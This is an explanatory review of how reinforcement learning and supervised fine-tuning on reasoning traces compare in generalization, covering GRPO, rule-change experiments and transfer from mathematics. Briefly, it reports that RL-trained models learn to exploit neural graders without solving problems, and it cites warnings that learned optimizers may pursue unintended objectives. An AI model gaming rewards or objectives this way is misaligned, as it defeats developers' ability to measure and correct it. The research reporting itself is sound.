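# Generalization after reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces

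## How do the two ways of training a reasoning model work?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before answering. Developers train such models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems and developers reward the attempts that end in the right answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually ones that a stronger model wrote. Both methods make the model better at the kind of problem it trains on, but researchers disagree about whether the improvement carries over to other kinds. A slogan from 2025, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", framed that debate. Most of the controlled comparisons use open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

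### Base models, policies and traces

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the sequence. A base model has only been through pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model asked for the capital of France continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

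Reinforcement learning has its own word for the thing under training. A policy is a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus whatever tokens the response already contains, and the action is the next token, so the model itself is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for its parameters. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its $T$ tokens:

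$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The prefix $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before token $t$. Much of the later argument depends on where this prefix came from.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Long traces contain exploration, checking and backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and resumes from an earlier point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model of that name and the smaller models distilled from it. In one trace from the report, a model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait" and goes back over the steps from the start. DeepSeek-AI let such traces run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.

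### Imitating a trace

SFT begins with a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts paired with demonstrated responses. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, state the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in the standard form:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the demonstrated trace, then adding up the results. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.61. Training therefore pushes the model to change mostly where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written itself. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. In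 fine-tuning, as Lambert notes, a mask usually removes the prompt's tokens from the sum, so that the model practises writing responses and not questions.

People can write the demonstrations, but long traces are usually generated by another model. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, and in work on reasoning the word normally means SFT on the teacher's traces. Hou and colleagues used a typical method. For each question in a set of mathematics problems, they sampled up to 128 solutions from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and kept one that reached the correct answer, if any did. This gave them 15,607 worked examples. They checked only the final answer, so a trace with muddled reasoning can still be included.

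During SFT, the student predicts token $t$ from the teacher's first $t-1$ tokens. Suppose the student, writing on its own, would make a mistake in the third line of a solution. The training text continues from the teacher's third line instead, so the data doesn't show what to do after the student's own mistake. After training, the student has to continue from prefixes it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Lambert uses the standard term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between the distributions of prefixes in training and in use. Long traces reduce the problem somewhat because teachers also make and correct mistakes in them, but a weaker student may make different mistakes.

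### Rewarding an attempt

Outcome RL needs questions and an automatic way to check final answers, but no worked solutions. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

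In each round, the current model first samples a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, to a single question. Hou and colleagues use groups of 8, *DeepSeek-R1* uses groups of 16, and Shao and colleagues use groups of 64.

A program then checks the answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It works through the additions and puts 77 in a box. A short script extracts the boxed number and gives a reward of 1 because it matches the correct answer. For programming problems, test cases replace the script. The run behind *DeepSeek-R1* also used an equally weighted reward for marking off the reasoning with the prescribed tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The developers did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks because, in their experience, models trained with large-scale RL find ways to get high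 scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

The third step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take a group of four in which only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 once and −0.25 three times; their squares add up to 0.75, a quarter of that is 0.1875, and the square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (This follows the formula as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, with division by the group size. Code that divides by one less than the group size arrives at 1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the update and not its direction.)

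The advantage a correct response gets depends on how the rest of its group did. If half the group is right, a correct response gets an advantage of 1. If it is the only correct one among sixteen, it gets 3.87. Lambert describes a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, which removes the extra weight on groups where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. He points out that this also reduces the weight on a lone success on a hard problem, which may be exactly what the model should learn from.

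When every response in the group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the question contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's main limitations. It happens when problems are too easy or too hard, so many teams filter their questions beforehand. Lambert reports that they keep those the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Outcome RL can reward a correct answer only if it appears in the samples, so it depends on the model already succeeding occasionally.

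The last step is the update. Every token of response $i$ takes on that response's advantage, and token $t$ of that response gets the score

$$s_{i,t}=\begin{cases}A_i\,\min(w_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i\,\max(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i<0\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the score, averaged first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group. Here $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The ratio starts at 1. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the token more likely, but only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a token that has become 20 percent more likely gets no further increase from this batch. Tokens in below-average responses become less likely, down to the corresponding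 limit at $1-\varepsilon$. The model then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run of 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses.

### One score or thousands of targets

Shao and colleagues show that both methods fit a single formula for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters:

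$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{source}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

SFT trains on a fixed dataset, and the coefficient $c$ is always 1. GRPO trains on the model's own current output, and $c$ depends on the reward and can be negative. So the two methods differ in who wrote the text and in how much each piece of text counts. These two factors can vary separately. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes its own solutions, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the rest go into ordinary SFT, so the text is the model's own but $c$ is still 1. Any experiment that simply compares RL with distillation changes both factors at once, and usually the amount of data as well. With groups of eight, RL uses eight attempts per question, while the matching SFT set often has one solution.

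The signals also differ in density. A demonstrated trace of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 targets, one per position, which is why Hou and colleagues call SFT sample-efficient. Under outcome RL, an attempt of the same length receives one score, which is applied to all 5,000 positions. The update therefore reinforces any pointless detour in a correct response, and it makes the sound steps in a wrong response less likely even if only the last line was wrong. Training separates useful steps from the rest only over a great many attempts. However, SFT trains the student to reproduce the teacher's particular wording, while an outcome reward gives the same score to every response that reaches the right answer.

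### On-policy data and KL divergence

Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from any other source, such as a person, a teacher model or an earlier version of the same model. In practice the distinction is less sharp. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the model after each, so the last batch came from a version of the model fifteen updates old. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ exists partly to correct for this. A teacher's traces usually differ from the student's current responses much more than these slightly outdated responses do.

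Training can be on-policy without being RL. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies a signal at every token, so the student gets dense feedback on prefixes it wrote itself. Lambert lists several large open models from 2026 whose developers use a version with multiple teachers late in training.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible tokens, it is $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that $P$ makes likely. The order of the distributions matters. If $P$ splits its probability evenly between two tokens and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.51 but $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.37. Researchers use KL divergence to describe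 how far training has moved a model from its starting point. The full GRPO objective also subtracts a multiple of the divergence from a reference copy of the model, to keep the trained model close to that copy, though according to Lambert many later reasoning runs omit this term.

### Three things that go by the name of generalization

A model generalizes in the most ordinary sense when it solves new problems of the kind it trained on. The dispute is about more demanding forms of generalization, and studies use the word for at least three of them.

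Some studies test models on rule variants, which change one stated rule of a task so that a memorized pattern of answers fails. For example, a chess puzzle might have knights move like bishops, with the change stated in the prompt. A player who had learned to read the rules and look ahead would handle this better than one who had learned typical solutions, which would no longer work.

Others test transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training set's subject, though how far outside varies a good deal. Shao and colleagues report "out of domain" gains on a Chinese mathematics benchmark, for example, after RL on questions from two English mathematics benchmarks. Hou and colleagues also train on mathematics but test on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and multilingual reasoning. A gain on the Chinese benchmark is weak evidence that a model would improve on such a varied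 set of tasks.

The third result is retention, which is whether the model can still do what it could do before. Lambert says that Tülu 3, an open model he helped build, kept a broad set of other abilities after RL on mathematics prompts alone. He presents this as practical experience and concedes that the general benefit of RL is hard to quantify. Retention is easy to confuse with transfer because both appear as a higher score than the rival method's on an unrelated benchmark. But a model that received no further training would have perfect retention and no transfer. A claim that RL generalizes better than SFT can therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

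The central question is which training method produces skills that still work when the rules change or the subject is new, and whether imitation teaches a model a procedure for reasoning or only how to produce text that looks like reasoning. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, ask this because a model with a reusable search procedure would also apply it in situations nobody demonstrated. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system that searches through its options as it runs can adapt to a new situation immediately, without further training. They warn that such a system might keep its abilities in new settings but not the objective its designers intended.

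## Which method copes when the rules of a task change?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game and a street-navigation task to train a model under one rule and test it under another, which the prompt spelled out. RL raised the model's score under the new rule, while further SFT lowered it, in one case almost to zero. Other researchers have since reproduced this difference, but found that much of it depends on what the supervised examples contain and when training stops.

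### A card game and a walk through a city

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. Their first task, GeneralPoints, is a version of the 24 game. The model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using the value of each card exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of them.

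Suppose the hand is K, 4, 4, 6. Under the training rule, the king counts as 10, so adding the cards is enough: 10 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 24. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13, so the sum is 27 and the model needs an equation such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4 = 24. A low score could mean that the model ignored the prompt and still treated the king as 10, or that it correctly read the king as 13 but failed to find an equation.

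The second task, V-IRL, uses street views from real cities. The model follows written directions along a route and decides at each point whether to turn, move forward or stop. In training it names turns by compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest", but in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". The written directions in the paper's examples contain both, as in "Turn right to face north", so the changed rule mostly requires the model to pick a different word from the same sentence. Both tasks also have a text-only version.

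Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT so that it would answer in the right format. They then trained two copies of that model separately, one with more SFT and one with RL (Proximal Policy Optimization). The SFT examples paired each prompt with an expert's answer. In the RL run, a program checked and scored each answer and returned a message. If the message marked the equation as incorrect, the model tried again, up to five times per hand. A correct equation earned 5 points, a legal one that did not equal 24 lost 1, one with numbers not on the cards lost 2, and other illegal equations lost 3.

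These are the results under the changed rules. The card-game figures are the percentage of hands solved within the allowed attempts, and the V-IRL figures are the percentage of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
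| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In every row, RL improved performance and SFT reduced it by a larger amount, so most of the gap between the methods comes from SFT's losses. On the text version of the card game, the model solved 3.5 more hands per hundred after RL, but still failed 85.

A single repeated mistake, rather than a complete loss of the ability to navigate, could explain most of the collapse to 1.3 percent in V-IRL. The example routes all begin with a turn, and a route ends after two wrong answers at the same point. A model that keeps naming the first turn by compass direction never reaches the straight stretches, where "forward" is correct under both rules. Step accuracy also overstates the successes. On the image version under the new rule, neither method completed more than 1 percent of routes.

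Chu and colleagues also ran tests that kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. In a card game, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones. RL raised the share of hands solved from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7. In a navigation task, they trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in nine cities around the world. RL raised the score from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, well above the previous best result of 44.0, while SFT lowered it to 11.1. That test has only 18 routes, so RL gained eleven routes and SFT lost one. The RL gain is convincing even on so small a test, but a difference of one route is very weak evidence about SFT.

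In the image version of the card game, SFT never got far above 30 percent even under the training rule, although Chu and colleagues tried ten more configurations with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen. RL improved the model's recognition of the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fits the many tokens of the calculation and neglects the few that name the cards. If so, the model never properly learned the task, and the result is weak evidence about how a skill carries over to new rules.

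### Conditions on the original result

RL needed the initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model gave long, rambling responses and the checker could not extract an answer from them. In one response, the model began writing a Python program to search for the equation. They point out that this does not contradict *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes successful RL without prior SFT, because the two studies used different base models.

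RL also failed after too much SFT. It did not restore the lost ability in a V-IRL checkpoint that had less than 1 percent step accuracy under the new rule. When the directions were to turn right to face northwest and the prompt allowed only left and right, this model answered "northwest".

In the text card game, RL's ability to generalize to a new rule depends largely on a checker that tells the model when it is wrong and lets it try again. Chu and colleagues reran RL with different limits on the number of verification steps, using the same amount of compute each time. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 5.99 points with ten steps, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and 0.48 with one. The single-step version is the closest of these to ordinary outcome RL, where the model gets a score and no second try.

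Comparing the two methods at equal compute also gives SFT more training. RL has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and Chu and colleagues counted the compute this takes. They estimate that an SFT run with the same compute trains on roughly three times as many tokens as the RL run. The final SFT model therefore had much more opportunity to specialize in the training rule.

The supervised examples contained no reasoning traces. An expert answer in the card game was a short record of the cards, their numerical values and the equation. The experiment therefore compares RL with imitation of answers, though people often cite it as if it tested imitation of reasoning.

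Chu and colleagues tested whether better data would help by running SFT on card-game examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, which are closer to the model's input in RL. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT rather than its data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one alternative dataset. The new examples varied the attempts but not the rule, so the model could still fit them without using the line that gave the value of a king.

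### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested that conclusion by changing the data in two other ways. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the text card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets.

Lin and colleagues first reproduced the failure in Sokoban. They trained Qwen and Llama on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told the models to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead. After SFT on answers alone, both models scored zero on all three. To find out why, the researchers built "fake environments", where the prompt gives new commands but the scoring still follows the old ones. A model that had forgotten how to play would fail here too, but Qwen solved 93 percent of the puzzles and Llama 90 percent, nearly as many as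 in the original version. Both could still play Sokoban, but they ignored the new instructions.

Llama did the same in the card game, where it solved 68 percent of the fake hands and 71 percent of the ordinary ones. Qwen, however, solved only 1 percent of the fake hands and kept some ability under new rules, so ignoring the prompt cannot fully explain its low scores.

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a model doesn't need to use an instruction that never changes, so they varied the instructions. In Sokoban, each training example replaced the four commands with random words and explained what they meant. In the card game, face cards took different values across examples, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with chains of thought. The RL models in their comparison were briefly trained with SFT on these chains of thought before training with GRPO.

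The table gives the percentage of card-game hands solved, with Qwen first and Llama second.

| Training | Face cards count 10 | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
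| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

When face cards counted as 5, varied prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the examples contained no reasoning. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, which is the test Chu and colleagues used, accuracy with varied prompts was still only 6 or 7 percent. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the instruction-following failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but their results support a narrower claim.

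The hand with the king shows why. Varied prompts teach the model to check what a king is worth, which corrects the first mistake. But the model has never had to calculate with numbers above 10, so it may still fail to find the equation. Accuracy on that test rose from below 10 percent to 86 percent only with the examples that included written reasoning.

Sokoban shows a similar division. With varied prompts and answers without reasoning, Qwen solved 84 to 92 percent of the puzzles with renamed commands, but its score on a larger grid with two boxes dropped from 19 to 9 percent. Adding reasoning to the answers brought that score to 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for RL. RL clearly beat the combination of varied prompts and reasoning in only one test in the comparison, Llama's game with five cards, by 37 percent to 23.

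Lin and colleagues report no RL run with varied prompts, which gives the varied-prompt models an advantage over RL in these tables. It is fairer to compare RL with SFT on reasoning when both use a fixed prompt. In the card game, SFT was ahead by 3 to 11 points under every changed value for the face cards. In Sokoban, Qwen scored 80 with SFT and 69 with RL when commands were numbered, but 22 with SFT and 55 with RL when they were arbitrary symbols. Llama's RL run went badly, reaching only 43 percent on ordinary Sokoban compared with 99 for SFT on reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how RL generalizes.

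To make the SFT examples, Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each of the two tasks, sampled 16 responses per question and kept the correct ones. The student therefore imitated a model trained with RL, though it hadn't gone through much RL itself. The results show that SFT can pass on a skill that holds up under new rules, but not that SFT could have produced the skill without RL somewhere in the process.

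For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests in the table, including those with changed rules. Someone training a model for rules that are still unknown couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. This selection method probably favors SFT on bare answers most, since its accuracy under new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed. The selection method is less likely to explain scores near 90 percent.

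Lin and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage without changing the examples, by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting parameters. With a strong penalty, Llama's scores on the renamed Sokoban commands rose from zero to between 48 and 67 percent, while its score on the original version fell from 92 to 77. In the card game, no version of the penalty got either model above 10 percent on face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. The penalty seems to help a model keep reading instructions, but it doesn't teach the model the arithmetic.

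### Accuracy along the training run

Jin and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-7B without changing the examples. They tested the models throughout SFT, not only at the end, to find out when accuracy under the new rule fell. Their first account, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), is an unfinished draft that still contains notes to the co-authors. It reports that Llama's accuracy under the new rule rises to 17.5 percent early in SFT, falls to 9.0 percent by the end and recovers to 15.4 percent after RL. Qwen's accuracy goes from 19.7 percent to 17.1 percent and back to 19.7 percent.

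So SFT at first improved the model's accuracy under a rule it had never trained on. RL usually starts where SFT ends, and a comparison that also starts there misses this rise and credits RL with accuracy the model had already reached during SFT.

The test set has only 234 hands, so these results should be read with caution. Qwen lost and then regained six hands, or about 2.6 points, which is close to the standard error of about 2.5 points for a score near 18 percent. Llama's fall from 41 hands to 21 is harder to attribute to chance. The draft reports that RL restored 85 percent of what Llama had lost, but the accuracies it lists give 75 percent.

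The fuller version is Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. It adds RL runs from many different points along the SFT run. For Llama, RL improved accuracy under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. For Qwen, the results are available checkpoint by checkpoint:

| SFT checkpoints where RL began | Range of accuracy before RL (%) | Range after RL (%) | Effect of RL |
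|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 17.5 to 19.7 | 13.3 to 17.1 | Lower every time |
| 400 to 1,100 | 12.0 to 16.7 | 15.0 to 19.7 | Higher every time |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 12.8 to 18.0 | 7.7 to 12.0 | Lower every time |

Most of these differences amount to only a few hands, so no single one would prove much. The pattern is more persuasive, because RL helped at eight consecutive checkpoints and hurt at the other eight. Its largest gain was 5.6 points and its largest loss was 9.4. The best result after RL, 19.7 percent, only equals the best SFT checkpoint. The unqualified claim that RL generalizes is therefore too strong, even for the game it was based on.

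Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to how little the rewards vary. RL trains under the old rule, where a weak model almost never succeeds and an over-trained one almost always does, so in both cases there are few differences between attempts to learn from. They estimate that RL works when the model already solves roughly 40 to 80 percent of hands under that rule. This would explain why Chu and colleagues could rescue neither the base model nor the over-trained one.

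This can't fully explain the Qwen results, though. The model solved 32 percent of hands under the training rule at both checkpoint 300 and checkpoint 500, yet RL lowered its accuracy under the new rule when started from checkpoint 300 and raised it when started from checkpoint 500.

The early rise in accuracy during SFT also has more than one cause. In a run where Jin and colleagues classified the errors, 80 percent of the model's answers were illegally formatted at the start, and it solved nothing. Twenty checkpoints later, fewer than 1 percent of answers had a bad format and accuracy had reached 10 percent, so part of the early gain came from learning how to write down an answer. Accuracy then rose to 17.5 percent at checkpoint 140, with format errors already near zero, and Jin and colleagues attribute this later gain to better arithmetic.

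One could stop SFT at its peak and skip RL, but only with a test of the new rule, because loss and accuracy under the training rule kept improving long after the peak. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the peak look somewhat better than it is. RL has a practical advantage here because it can repair a model that was trained past its peak without anyone noticing, provided SFT hasn't gone on for too long. But RL can also go on for too long. Jin and colleagues report that continuing it further lowered accuracy under both rules.

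The same broad pattern appeared on a navigation task like V-IRL and on a matrix problem, where the model was trained to find a matrix's rank and then had to compute a determinant. In each case RL beat the final SFT checkpoint, but some earlier SFT checkpoint beat RL.

An experiment with long reasoning traces found a seemingly similar pattern beyond such small tasks, but it concerns forgetting and does not show how a newly learned skill copes with a changed rule. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Open-R1, a public dataset from an effort to reproduce *DeepSeek-R1*, and then ran RL on mathematics problems. The average on six tests of other abilities, including science questions, instruction following and safety, fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 after SFT and was 54.6 after RL. The peak scores match those of the model before any fine-tuning, so SFT never improved these abilities, although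 it had improved performance in the card game.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the decline in the model's weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. Training barely changed the strengths, and resetting them made almost no difference. The directions mattered much more. When they restored the SFT model's directions in the RL-trained Llama, its accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2 to 10.6 percent. This is limited evidence about the cause, because if the strengths hardly change, restoring the old directions nearly restores the old matrix, and the old behavior should return whatever caused the change.

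A modified form of SFT that blocks updates along the strongest directions provides more useful evidence. At checkpoint 800, it solved 11.5 percent of hands under the new rule, compared with 6.0 percent for ordinary SFT, and it also did slightly better under the training rule. The benefit varied between checkpoints, and Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary.

### What remains of the claim

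The original claim holds up best for SFT that trains a model for a long time on short answers under a rule that never changes. A model trained this way tends to stop adapting when the prompt states a different rule. Chu et al., Lin et al. and Jin et al. all observed this, although Qwen was more resistant than the Llama models in the card game. RL from the same starting point usually did less harm and sometimes improved performance modestly.

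The slogan's explanation, that SFT fails because imitation can only memorize, holds up less well. If it were right, changing the examples shouldn't have helped, yet adding written reasoning took both of Lin and colleagues' models to 86 percent on the original test. The earlier dispute also looks rather small beside this result, because the methods that Chu's and Jin's teams compared all left the model failing at least four hands in five. The scores come from different models and test procedures, so the exact gap means little, but including reasoning in the examples seems to matter far more in this game than choosing between SFT on bare answers and RL.

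RL still has one advantage, because it needed only a checker and a single rule, whereas SFT needed someone to supply good reasoning or guess which instructions might change. In the one experiment where SFT matched RL, the reasoning came from a model that had learned the task through RL. Repeating the comparison with traces from people, or from a model with no RL on the task, would test whether SFT can match RL without that help. All of these experiments used models with 11 billion parameters or fewer, and training might be less likely to make a larger model ignore its instructions.

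## Which method carries over from mathematics to other subjects?

The card-game and street-route experiments each changed a rule within a single task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how training on mathematics affects a model's other abilities. They trained the same model on the same mathematics questions, once with each method. RL raised the model's scores on every test outside mathematics, while SFT lowered most of them, some almost to zero. Later comparisons mostly support RL's advantage outside mathematics, but much of the gap comes from damage done by SFT, and part of that damage may be to how the model presents its answers.

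### One base model, trained both ways

Huan and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they trained the model on solutions with correct final answers, which the larger Qwen3-32B had generated in its "thinking" mode, a setting that produces long traces. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. Both runs went through the questions about one and a half times, but RL sampled 16 attempts per question each time, about 1.1 million responses in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was fifty times higher for SFT.

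The table shows percentage scores on three groups of four tests. The first group covers mathematics, the second covers other kinds of reasoning, and the third covers what Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (varied problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
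| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
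| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT carried over to science questions almost as well as RL, gaining 13 points to RL's 15. The two methods differed more in programming and most on the non-reasoning tasks.

Some of the SFT scores are too low for forgetting alone to explain. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. The SFT model scored 2.3 percent, so it must usually have failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognize.

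A model can score worse on a test without having forgotten anything. Huan and colleagues tested the finished Qwen3-14B, which its developers tuned for general use, with thinking mode off and on. Turning thinking on lowered its score from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA, from 90.5 to 42.9 on IFEval and from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval. The parameters were the same in both modes, so forgetting didn't cause these drops. The SFT model may also have kept abilities that the tests missed because its traces were long. But long traces can't be the whole explanation, because a second SFT model, trained on solutions the teacher wrote with thinking off, scored only 5.3 on CoQA and 3.3 on HaluEval.

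Presentation failures can still matter to users. In one test, the models had to repeat the request word for word, with nothing before it, and then write a resignation email. The RL model did this. The SFT model broke the instruction by starting with "Okay, so I need to", then went over the same points for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email.

RL's gain on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, probably also overstates how much carries over from mathematics. Both methods raised the base model's score from 10.7 to above 65, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 54.3 for the same base model. Much of the apparent gain probably came from learning to answer in the form the test expected.

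### Measuring transfer in published models

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. To compare them, they defined a transferability index. They first take the change on each test as a fraction of the starting score, then average these fractions over the $n$ tests in a group:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i-s_i}{s_i}$$

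Here $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ before training and $a_i$ is the score after it. The index divides the gain in a group outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{index}=100\times\frac{G_{\text{group}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

For the RL model in the table, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. On the non-reasoning tests they are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.52. Dividing the second average by the first, before rounding, and multiplying by 100 gives an index of +29.3. The same calculation for the SFT model gives −41.2.

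The sign of the index is more informative than its size, because low starting scores strongly affect the size. Without CoQA, RL's index would fall from +29.3 to about +5. Among the published models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL has the highest non-reasoning index, +104.5. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its other two non-reasoning scores fell slightly.

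For other reasoning tasks, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for their RL model and 68.6 for their SFT model. Recalculating the index from their scores gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, so RL no longer leads. Both figures depend mostly on ACPBench. Without it, the index is about 15 for RL and about zero for SFT, which is a better reason than the reported indices to think that RL transferred more.

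Among the published models, SFT and RL again differ most clearly on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues report negative indices for all nine SFT models, from −3.1 to −166.3, and positive indices for five of the six RL models. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models have positive indices, and some score higher than RL models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, scores 33.4, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model of the same size, scores 10.0.

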